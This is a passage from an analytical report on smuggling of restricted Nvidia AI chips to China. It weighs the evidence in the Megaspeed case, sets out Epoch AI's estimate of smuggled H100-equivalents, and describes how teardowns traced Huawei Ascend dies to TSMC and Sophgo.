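Double counting could also inflate the total. A server is counted twice if it enters Indonesia and later moves to Malaysia, or if it returns after a repair abroad. But the real gap could be larger than 50,000, because Bloomberg's total is a minimum and covers imports into two countries, while Nvidia inspected sites in three.

Nvidia's explanation is that the chips are in storage. Fifty thousand chips would fill 6,250 eight-chip servers or almost 700 GB300 racks, each of which can weigh more than 1.5 tonnes. At the average import price of about $34,000 per chip, they would be worth $1.7 billion. A company that rents out chips earns nothing from them while they are in a warehouse, although it may have to wait for a data centre to be ready. To confirm the explanation, inspectors would have to open the boxes and run a random sample of the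 machines, since the alleged smugglers in the Supermicro case filled warehouses with dummies. The location software that Nvidia now plans to require of foreign buyers can't help while a server is switched off.

Electricity bills could show how many of the chips were running. If half were H100s and half GB200s, SpaceX's figures imply that all 136,000 would need about 250 megawatts of IT power and 86,000 would need about 160 megawatts. A reading near 160 would mean that the other 50,000 were idle or elsewhere, but it would not show whether they were in a warehouse in Johor or a data centre in Shanghai.

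Trade records rarely identify **diversion** as such. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million, enough to buy about 400 chips at Megaspeed's average price. C4ADS believes its findings almost certainly understate the problem. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips had gone to China, the smugglers would probably have declared them as something else, so the chips' absence from export records would not clear the company.

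On November 12, 2026, Megaspeed said that an American law firm would make a full inventory of its GPUs, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. To be useful, the inventory would have to start from the server makers' serial numbers, because if the lawyers start from Megaspeed's list, they could repeat Nvidia's mistake.

### Aivres and the purchase records

Reuters reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, in which Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*. That is almost three times the value of its known imports. The approvals cover customer deposits, data centre agreements and loans as well as equipment orders, so the same server could appear several times, and the gap does not show that two-thirds of the hardware is missing.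 To compare the contracts fairly with the customs data, an assessor would need to count only the equipment orders and exclude any that the seller had cancelled or not yet delivered.

One such order was for 440 Blackwell systems, for a total of $1.52 billion. At that price, each system was probably a rack of 72 chips, so the order would be about 31,700 GPUs, almost a quarter of Megaspeed's known imports.

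Some of the most important purchases were from Aivres Systems, a server maker in California. Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, owns one-third of Aivres's parent company, according to PC Gamer's *The WSJ says it's tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips ended up*. The United States blacklisted Inspur in 2023 over concerns that it was acquiring American technology for China's military. Neither company responded to Reuters. Nvidia said it was completing its checks on Aivres and had no plans to sell to the company.

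Aivres's serial numbers and delivery records could help explain the difference between the import records and the number of chips counted on site. Inspur's stake is a reason to compare those records with Nvidia's, but it is not evidence that any server went to China. The papers that Reuters reviewed do not show hardware reaching China or identify the final users.

### From 7Road to Swiftdata

Megaspeed began as the overseas subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese games company. In early 2023, about five months after the United States restricted chip exports to China, 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company owned by Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le. That November she sold it to Swiftdata, a Singapore company owned by Tan Yong Pong, who is now Megaspeed's chief executive. Four days later, according to Thairath Online, Nvidia appointed Megaspeed an official cloud partner.

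The dates matter because, under BIS's October 2023 rule on ultimate parents, Megaspeed would have counted as Chinese under 7Road but does not under Swiftdata, if Tan is the real owner. Nvidia has said that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders and that its owners and operations are entirely outside China. C4ADS is less certain and describes a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China.

A corporate register can confirm who a company's shareholders and directors were on a given date, but it may not reveal that a shareholder is acting for someone else, or that a person with no formal position gives the orders. Alice Huang was a director of Megaspeed only from March to November 2023, according to The Straits Times, but the company says she left in August 2025. Between those two departure dates, she called herself chief executive on LinkedIn. Nvidia told The New York Times that she was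 a sales executive, but an Nvidia travel schedule from July 2025 listed her as "Megaspeed chairwoman", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*. Signatures on purchase orders and bank documents would be better evidence of who ran the company.

Even finding the right company register can be hard. A US blacklist places PT Megaspeed International in Malaysia, but "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company, and Malaysia's trade ministry counts only Speedmatrix and MSFusion as Malaysian, according to NextShark.

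*Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation published in The Business Times, includes Gregory Allen's account of how Nvidia checked buyers. In spring 2025, when Allen was at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, four Nvidia executives told him that the company checked where customers were incorporated, whether they had Chinese owners, who was backing them and whether they had enough power for the chips. On paper, Megaspeed would have passed the checks on incorporation and ownership after November 2023. Who was backing it was a harder question, because it ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and went on to import hardware worth 800 times that amount.

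### Alibaba's prepayment and what it took in return

Much of the money seems to have come from Alibaba. Its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, signed a service agreement with Megaspeed on January 8, 2024. Filings in Singapore's corporate register show that Apex prepaid up to $474 million under that agreement on June 18, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times, *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling*. In return, Megaspeed pledged its shares in Speedmatrix, its Malaysian subsidiary. A pledge gives a creditor a claim on an asset if the other party does not deliver.

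The customs data fit these dates. Indonesian customs recorded 60 H200 servers for Megaspeed on June 12, and 30 servers with H800 chips entered Malaysia on June 21. A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg the payment was in effect a deposit, and that companies like Megaspeed normally wait for a guaranteed customer before buying chips.

Another anonymous source told Reuters that Apex later prepaid far more, about $4.2 billion, to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity in Southeast Asia and received some of their assets as collateral, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. Nobody has said how much went to the other companies, so it would be wrong to match the sum to Megaspeed's imports, even though it is close to their value.

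Megaspeed's internal documents give a better idea of who paid for what. One entry records a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 systems, or $3.45 million per system, the same price per system as in the order for 440. If the systems were similar, the deposit covered their full price, so Megaspeed bought them almost entirely with its customer's money.

The register filings suggest who financed the hardware and who uses it remotely, details that customs entries normally leave out. They also date the business relationship to five months before the first imports and show who has a claim on the hardware if Megaspeed fails.

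They can help with the count as well. Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.1 billion at the end of 2024. At Megaspeed's average import price, that would be about 62,000 chips if Speedmatrix owned nothing else. An assessor with the dated customs entries could check whether it had imported much more than that by then. If it had, it might have sold some of the hardware, or the chips might belong to another company. Apex should also have kept a list of the assets it had a claim on, which would provide a third count to compare with Bloomberg's and Nvidia's.

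None of this shows that Apex took part in smuggling. The prepayments could plausibly be rent, and a customer that can already use the chips from China has less reason to bring them there. Apex would also lose its collateral if someone removed the servers from Malaysia without its consent. But a customer that had paid for most of the hardware would have had considerable influence over where it went. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted advanced chips subject to US restrictions.

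### The official inquiry

In November 2026, the US Commerce and Justice departments published a timeline of their investigation, which MeriTalk, a government technology news site, summarises. The table adds two later steps from the Bloomberg and Reuters reports.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an inquiry into Megaspeed |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for its sales records |
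| June 2025 | BIS and Singapore's authorities carry out an on-site check and interview Alice Huang; Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list |
| Late 2025 | The Justice Department asks BIS to pause its own work |
| November 23, 2026 | Commerce adds Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to the Entity List |

Officials may have learned little about the number of chips from the on-site check. If it took place in Singapore, as the role of Singapore's police suggests, they could have examined an office and its records but not the hardware, which according to Prime Minister Wong never entered the country. US officials reportedly found restricted chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian site with ties to Megaspeed, according to Newsmax's *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025), which describes a senator's letter about the case. The boxed chips are consistent with Nvidia's explanation, but also with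 a plan to ship them elsewhere.

Suppliers need a licence to sell US goods to companies on the Entity List, and in this case BIS will refuse one by default. BIS based the listing on a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. The listing is a judgement about risk, and BIS did not say which chips it meant or who might receive them.

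Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says inspections by Nvidia and by US and Malaysian authorities found no violations, according to NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*. It also says Singapore's investigation into alleged diversion ended in 2026 without action against it. But Wong said on November 24 that Singapore would continue to investigate the company.

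### How reliable were Nvidia's checks?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a new account of the inspections in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. He said servers often stay in boxes for weeks or months before installation, and that Nvidia came to believe "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, he said this led Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, to put Megaspeed on the "no sell" list.

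Teter did that in June 2025. Five months later, Nvidia told Bloomberg that everything was where it should be, but did not mention the list. Its staff may have seen the remaining boxes by then, or its assurance may have covered only the hardware they could inspect. A dated report of each visit, with the number of boxes closed and opened, would show which explanation is right.

Huang also testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, but was still investigating. He conceded that other parties had smuggled servers with Nvidia chips into China, and said the problem arose several sales after Nvidia's own. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked him about a November 2025 interview in which he said Nvidia had found "no diversion". He replied that the company's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed had diverted chips, according to Engadget's *6 key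 takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

The "no sell" list did not stop deliveries. The New York Times found shipping records showing that more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026. The GB300s that Megaspeed imported in November probably account for most of it. Teter said in November 2026 that the block was still in place, but Nvidia has not explained the shipments. Server makers may have bought the chips before June or never learned of the block. Either way, the block was poor evidence that Megaspeed had stopped buying Nvidia hardware.

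It is also unclear who at Nvidia was responsible for the checks. Huang told House members that Teter was, but Teter denied this to them, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). The New York Times found that about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work in trade compliance.

Nvidia's checks on Megaspeed should not be treated as independent, because Nvidia has a commercial interest.

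BIS could have tested Nvidia's figures, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that BIS staff had to send all requests to Nvidia through Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, or get his approval for them. The requirement followed a call in which Teter asked Kessler about the investigation. BIS says it handles all enforcement "strictly by the book", and NDTV Profit notes there is no evidence that Kessler told investigators to change their findings.

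### Blackwell servers in Shanghai

In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that restricted chips were at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a data centre in Shanghai linked to Alice Huang. The evidence came from loan documents, which showed that a company called Shanghai Shuoyao had offered a GB300 rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). The lender's filing included the rack's serial number.

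Bloomberg's reporters looked up the number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, had built the rack, and that the model name matched its GB300 product, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The number is therefore genuine. Someone could have copied it from a rack in another country, but the lender had a strong reason to check that its collateral existed. The loan was about four times what Megaspeed paid for a Blackwell rack, so Shuoyao probably pledged other assets too, or such racks cost far more in China.

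A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server and 32 H200 servers at the site in its loan documents, but gave no serial numbers. Customs data also show that Kezhan received a suspicious shipment worth $11 million by air from Malaysia in May 2025. The paperwork described the goods as "storage chassis", but the product code was for computing servers and each unit cost $264,108. That is far too much for a storage chassis and about right for a server with Hopper chips. At that price, $11 million would buy about 42 units, which could hold some 330 chips.

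Several links connect the site to Megaspeed. Shuoyao confirmed that it provides services to Megaspeed and called the relationship ordinary commercial cooperation. In 2024 Megaspeed showed investors an artist's impression of the Shanghai project, presenting it as its own largest data centre without naming the country. Megaspeed's former parent, 7Road, owns 16.7% of Kezhan through a subsidiary, and the Chinese news outlet Caixin reported that Alice Huang controls the company that owns the rest.

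But Bloomberg says it has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted hardware to the site. Warren went further at the Senate hearing, saying that Megaspeed's chips were "reportedly popping up illegally" in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). To support that claim, someone would have to match the serial number of hardware in Shanghai with that of hardware a server maker had sold to Megaspeed.

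The finds are also far smaller than the gap between the counts. The GB300 rack, the 32 H200 servers and the air shipment come to at most about 660 chips, or fewer if some of the H200 servers arrived in that shipment. But the loan documents cover only hardware that companies used as collateral, so the site could hold many more chips. Gigabyte would not tell Bloomberg who had bought the GB300 rack or when. Gigabyte's sales record should show the first buyer, and investigators could trace the rack from there.

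## Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips

The servers in the Supermicro case and Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips reflect only the allegations that have become public. An estimate of all the restricted chips China has obtained must also include undetected smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

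The median estimate would be about a third of the AI computing capacity in China and 3% of the world's. At the upper end of the interval, smuggled chips would make up more than half of China's capacity. The estimate covers only hardware that entered China, so it leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The researchers made two estimates from different evidence and blended them. Both come from Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result, and 90% of the results lie within the interval.

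### Starting from alleged diversions

For one estimate, the researchers used indictments and news reports to list 12 alleged smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for 89% of the H100-equivalents, with 141,000 and 111,000 respectively. Of the other ten cases, the largest involves about 10,000 H100s and the smallest involves a college student with six chips.

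Some of these chips may never have reached China. Prosecutors say most of the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Supermicro case did, so the researchers count between half and all of them. For Megaspeed, where the only evidence is a gap between two counts, they allow for anything from zero to 50,000 chips. They also assume the reports in general are about 80% accurate.

The researchers then divide by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that journalists or investigators have found. Their median estimate is 25%, influenced by studies of tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). They expect a higher rate than for some other illegal trades because catching a smuggler once can expose earlier shipments.

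A simplified version fits on a few lines. It uses the middle of each range:

Supermicro: 141,000 × 0.75 = 106,000

Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.5 = 55,500

Other cases: 30,000

(106,000 + 55,500 + 30,000) × 0.8 = about 153,000

At a detection rate of 25%, the total is 153,000 ÷ 0.25 = 612,000 H100-equivalents. The table shows the totals at other rates, and the totals if none or all of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. Epoch AI gives the 90% range for the detection rate as 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note, so the table includes both upper limits.

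| Detection rate | No Megaspeed chips | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,090,000 | 1,530,000 | 1,970,000 |
| 25% | 434,000 | 612,000 | 790,000 |
| 60% | 181,000 | 255,000 | 329,000 |
| 80% | 136,000 | 191,000 | 247,000 |

The full simulation gave a median of about 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate affects the estimate most, especially at the low end, and nobody can measure it.

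The calculation also magnifies any mistake in the list. At a 25% detection rate, the Megaspeed gap alone can change the total by more than 350,000 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia says it has found the missing hardware in warehouses. The Supermicro figure depends on an assumed price. Epoch AI's estimate of 80,000 chips for $2.5 billion implies a price of about $31,000 each. If an eight-chip server cost $300,000 with H100s and $500,000 with B200s, the same money would buy about 50,000 chips, and the total would fall by roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents.

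### Starting from sellers in China

For the other estimate, the researchers multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Selling these chips is legal in China, so many sellers advertise openly.

The method comes from Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 sellers in 2024 and spoken to 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist found a similar number on three Chinese websites. Some of these might be fake, and other sellers might be hidden, so they assumed the true number was between 38 and 150. They put average sales at 17 to 1,000 chips a month per seller, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

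Since these ranges are so wide, it makes sense to take the middle by ratio. That gives 75 sellers, about twice the minimum and half the maximum, and 1,560 chips a year each:

75 × 1,560 = 117,000 chips a year

Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and that end users arrange the rest themselves. Dividing the estimate of the sellers' sales by 0.82 gives a total of about 143,000 smuggled chips. The estimate of the sellers' sales runs from fewer than 8,000 chips, with both ranges at their minimum, to 1.8 million, with both at their maximum.

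The weakest input is annual sales per seller. The news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected suggest an average of about 200 chips, which would give 15,000 chips for 75 sellers. They chose a much higher range because reporters had also found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. A few sellers handling orders that large could account for most of the market, but reporters are more likely to hear about unusually large orders.

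For 2025, Epoch AI widened its estimated range for the number of sellers to between 20 and 200, because fewer journalists had counted them. It also allowed for larger sales between April and July, when the United States restricted the H20. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of chips in that period, almost $400 million of it through one seller, Gate of the Era. For the two years combined, this method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

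### Why the combined figure is higher than expected

Epoch AI gave more weight to the estimate from alleged diversions because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is nevertheless 660,000, which is closer to the other estimate of 700,000 than to the 530,000 from alleged diversions.

This is because the researchers averaged the individual simulation results, not the two medians. Suppose that two estimates each have three equally likely results: 400,000, 600,000 and 1.1 million. Both medians are 600,000. But if you average each result from one estimate with each result from the other, the median of the nine averages is 750,000, because the high results lie further from the original median than the low ones. Averaging also makes the interval narrower, because extreme averages are rare when both estimates have to be extreme at once.

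The narrower interval is justified only if the two estimates tend to be wrong for different reasons. They mostly use different evidence, but five cases appear in both, and some of the servers the Financial Times found on sale may have come from the Supermicro scheme.

### Earlier estimates

Earlier in 2026, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, had estimated the smuggled total at 452,000 H100-equivalents. The table uses Epoch AI's comparison of the three estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets.

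| | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | – | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |

The estimates differ more in H100-equivalents than in chips, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. ChinaTalk's total adds 312,000 to the CNAS estimate for 2024, which ChinaTalk rounded to 140,000 chips and counted entirely as H100s. With Epoch AI's conversion, which allows for older A100s, the total would be about 415,000.

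The three results look similar partly because they share a model. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about sellers from the same paper. If Grunewald and Fist overestimated a typical seller's sales, all three totals are probably too high. Epoch AI's figures for chip ownership are not an independent check, because the group added its smuggling estimate to them on April 30, according to its changelog (Epoch AI (2026)).

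Grunewald and Fist also considered larger schemes, in which cloud companies in Southeast Asia order tens of thousands of chips and send some to China. They gave these schemes only about a 20% chance of being a major route in 2024. The two largest allegations on Epoch AI's list are now more like these schemes than a market of small sellers.

### Nvidia's objection and newer evidence

In October 2026 an Nvidia spokesperson called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and put it at less than half of one percent "in recent court cases", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. It is unclear what total the percentage refers to. If it is the world's stock of AI chips, Nvidia and Epoch AI could both be right. Half of one percent in court cases and 3% overall would mean that the courts have dealt with about a sixth of the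 smuggling, which is well within Epoch AI's range for the share detected.

Nvidia's comparison with China's own chips is less convincing. The spokesperson described China's domestic computing capacity as an ocean, but ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese manufacturers have supplied about 904,000 H100-equivalents. Even the lower end of Epoch AI's interval is about a third of that.

Trade statistics provide evidence that doesn't depend on allegations or sellers. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At Megaspeed's average import price, the difference would buy about 94,000 chips. Customs figures can disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods in transit, and some of the servers may not have contained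 AI chips. But if most of the difference is smuggling, this route would account for about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips.

SemiAnalysis gives a much higher figure. In November it estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. Tom's Hardware converts this into 1.5 to 2.1 million GPUs by counting only the power of the chips themselves. If SemiAnalysis meant whole servers, SpaceX's power figures would imply about 1.15 million H100s or 785,000 GB200s. Either would be well above Epoch AI's median. SemiAnalysis has not published a chip count or its method, and its total may include shipments from 2026.

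Another high figure is probably a mistake. In *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, Fernholz says Epoch AI estimated that about two million smuggled chips entered China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's April estimate was 466,000, and Fernholz does not explain the difference.

New allegations are hard to factor into Epoch AI's estimate. The Information has alleged that a network of companies in China and Singapore moved about 240,000 Nvidia chips, mostly H100s and H200s, into China, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. Reuters could not verify this. If an assessor added these chips to Epoch AI's list and kept the detection rate at 25%, the total would rise by about 750,000. But finding such a large network would suggest that journalists detect more than a quarter of all smuggling. The report also links Megaspeed to the network,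 so some of the chips may already be on the list. A single case can change an estimate considerably. In ChinaTalk's model, news of the Supermicro charges raised the median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

According to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026), the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, assumes that smugglers will bring 276,000 chips into China in 2026, or 4% of what American chip companies planned to produce. CNAS (2023) forecast an upper limit of about 4% of world production for 2025.

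Smuggling could have risen or fallen since then. The United States has allowed some H200 sales and broken up several alleged networks, but attempts continue. Malaysian customs seized 72 servers in June and another 30 in October.

### What a national total says about one developer

An assessor can use the estimate to judge how common smuggled chips are in China, but not to identify who has them. DeepSeek allegedly used several thousand smuggled Blackwells. If half of the 280,000 chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, DeepSeek would have needed only a few percent of them. The supply therefore makes the allegation plausible, but it would make a similar allegation against any other large Chinese developer plausible too.

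Even the low end of Epoch AI's interval, 290,000 H100-equivalents, would be enough for 29 clusters of 10,000 H100s, so official supply figures are a poor guide to what a Chinese site contains.

An assessor cannot assume that the national share of smuggled chips applies to each company. If a developer declares 20,000 lawful H100-equivalents, for example, the assessor cannot add 10,000 to make smuggled chips a third of the total. One seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, which suggests that many chips went to small buyers. The Supermicro case suggests that others went to a few very large ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* explains that its ownership data put all buyers in mainland China into one category, so the data do not show how smuggled chips were divided among companies.

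Evidence that does point to a particular organisation usually covers far fewer chips. In Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026, C4ADS found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips. Lava, an Israeli security firm, found 32 B300s in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company. It detected them through Nvidia's monitoring software, which operators sometimes leave accessible from outside without a password. Lava could not tell where the chips were, and they may belong to one of China Telecom's customers.

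According to Fernholz, the study that found signs of Blackwell training in model weights was by Will DePue of the research group Unemployment Labs, who examined models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. But any Blackwells that these companies rented abroad would not belong in Epoch AI's total.

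## Huawei's Ascend chips: identifying the factory from the chip itself

An assessor who finds a Huawei Ascend chip may not know which factory made it, whereas one who finds an H100 knows that TSMC made the silicon and wants to learn how the chip got there. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designs the Ascend chips, and TSMC made them until 2020. That year the United States extended its controls on Huawei to foreign goods made with American technology, including TSMC's chips. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. Huawei's main alternative was SMIC, China's largest foundry, and outsiders assumed that SMIC made the Ascend 910B, which came out in 2022.

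In 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, bought a Huawei accelerator card and ground down its processor. According to heise online's *Surprise*, the analysts found that TSMC had made the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported the finding on October 22, citing people familiar with the teardown.

TechInsights sells its analyses to subscribers, so the public knows about its measurements only through secondhand reports. But TSMC notified the US government and stopped shipments to a customer, and it would have had little reason to do so if it believed another foundry had made the die.

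### What a teardown examines

A single AI processor contains parts from several suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* lists a computing die, an input/output die, four stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and two dummy dies in the original Ascend 910. HBM consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another beside the processor, which lets data move very quickly between the memory and the processor.

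Analysts work from the outside inwards, and each step can identify a different company.

| What analysts examine | What they look for | Whom it can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Package markings | Brand, part number, date and batch codes | The seller, sometimes the packager |
| Die markings | Logos, part numbers and years in the metal layers | Usually the designer |
| Layout | Number and arrangement of cores, memory interfaces | The designer, and other chips with the same parts |
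| Transistor dimensions | Spacing of transistors and wires, size of memory cells | The foundry and its process |
| Memory stacks | Markings and dimensions of the memory dies | The memory maker and the generation |

The package markings are the weakest evidence, because anyone can grind them off and print new ones. After recording them, the analysts remove the package, separate the dies and look for markings on each die under a microscope. The designer chooses the die markings, so a customer acting for someone else could leave them out or change them.

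To see the layout, the analysts grind away the wiring layer by layer and photograph what is underneath. They also cut through a die and measure its transistors and wires with an electron microscope. These dimensions depend on the foundry's equipment and methods, and a customer has little control over them. TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis* covers the wiring layers and memory cells of the original Ascend 910 and identifies the process as TSMC's N7+.

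TSMC's chips are harder to tell apart from SMIC's than from most other foundries' because SMIC copied an earlier TSMC process, according to heise online. However, TechInsights had already attributed one of Huawei's phone processors to SMIC, so it knew what SMIC's version looked like.

### Tracing the die to Sophgo

heise online listed three possible explanations for the TSMC die. Huawei could have stored it since 2020, TSMC could still be working for Huawei directly or through another company, or SMIC could have copied TSMC's process more exactly than anyone expected. The stockpile was a serious possibility. In late 2023 Huawei had introduced a laptop with processors that TSMC made in 2020.

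Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the die matched chips that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered from TSMC, according to Prothom Alo's *TSMC suspended shipments to China firm after chip found on Huawei processor*. Neither a stockpile from Huawei's own orders nor a copy made by SMIC would explain why Sophgo had ordered the same design.

In a statement on October 27, Sophgo said that it complied with all laws and had never done business with Huawei, according to the Taipei Times (2024). It also said it had given TSMC a detailed report to prove this. Huawei said it had produced no chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules, and denied ever launching the 910B.

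Reuters could not determine how the die got into Huawei's product. Sophgo might have ordered it for Huawei or resold it later, or someone further down the supply chain might have diverted it. To find out, an investigator would need to know who drew the design, who paid for it and where TSMC sent the finished dies. The packager's records would be especially useful, because a packager had to join the dies to their memory before Huawei could use them.

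The number of dies is also uncertain. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million that matched Sophgo's design and probably went to Huawei, according to Claims Journal (2025). The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that Huawei obtained up to two million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Assessors could resolve the difference with TSMC's production records, but not with a teardown.

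### Who made the memory

TechInsights later took apart the newer Ascend 910C and announced in August 2025 that it had finished its first analyses. Strom, in *TSMC, Samsung components still found in Huawei's Ascend 910C*, reports that the firm found parts from TSMC and from the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix. The memory was HBM2E, an older generation, and both Korean companies say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls, according to the news aggregator Particle News.

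The teardown analysts could identify only who made the parts they examined, not how the dies reached Huawei or how many it obtained. Notebookcheck nevertheless treated the teardown as confirmation that Huawei had obtained almost three million dies through a shell company.

The memory alone does not prove that anyone broke the law. The United States added controls on certain high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. Before then, a Chinese company that was not on a blacklist might have bought the stacks lawfully and passed them to Huawei, though US rules could still have prohibited that transfer. An assessor would need the date of manufacture and the name of the first buyer. Samsung and SK Hynix could look these up if the stacks still carried readable batch codes.

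### What TSMC could have noticed

A foundry can make a chip without learning what it is for. In its January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that contracts may forbid a foundry from analysing the customer's design file, and that a chip's performance is hard to work out from the file. If another company packages the die, the foundry may never see the final product.

The size of the design could still have been a warning. BIS estimates a die's transistor count from two things that a foundry knows:

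transistor count = transistors per square millimetre × area of the die

A 7-nanometre process fits roughly 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a 500-square-millimetre die would have about 45 billion. From October 2023, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. This die would not have triggered the warning, but a packager could then have combined two of them side by side into a chip with about 90 billion. BIS later acknowledged this weakness and added that even a chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors can exceed the performance limits.

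The layout may have offered a better clue. TechInsights found interfaces for high-bandwidth memory in the original Ascend 910. A foundry that saw similar interfaces in a large new die could have guessed that the customer was building an AI processor, even if another company would add the memory.

Opinions differ on whether TSMC should have recognised Huawei's work. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* describes Sophgo's chip as closely resembling the Ascend 910, which TSMC had once made. An earlier Tom's Hardware comparison of die photographs found many similarities but also large differences, including fewer cores in the 910B. An engineer glancing at the two layouts might have missed the connection, but software that searched for reused blocks might have found it, if TSMC's contracts allowed the company to compare different customers' files.

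TechSpot argues that TSMC should have been suspicious when Sophgo, a small company known mostly for its links to the mining-hardware supplier Bitmain, ordered a complex and expensive AI die. That is a fair point, but the order was not absurd. The two companies share a co-founder, and two months before the discovery, a Taiwanese research institute had reported that Bitmain wanted to compete with Nvidia and AMD in AI chips.

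Heim said that the design was for AI and that TSMC should not have made it for any company headquartered in China. His criticism therefore applies whether or not TSMC could have detected Huawei. If he is right, TSMC needed a licence even if Sophgo was the real customer.

### Consequences for TSMC and Sophgo

In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping China AI chips made with 7-nanometre or more advanced processes. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) named 16 companies, 14 in China and two in Singapore. Most of them are Sophgo businesses or affiliates. As with Megaspeed, the bureau will normally refuse suppliers a licence to sell to them.

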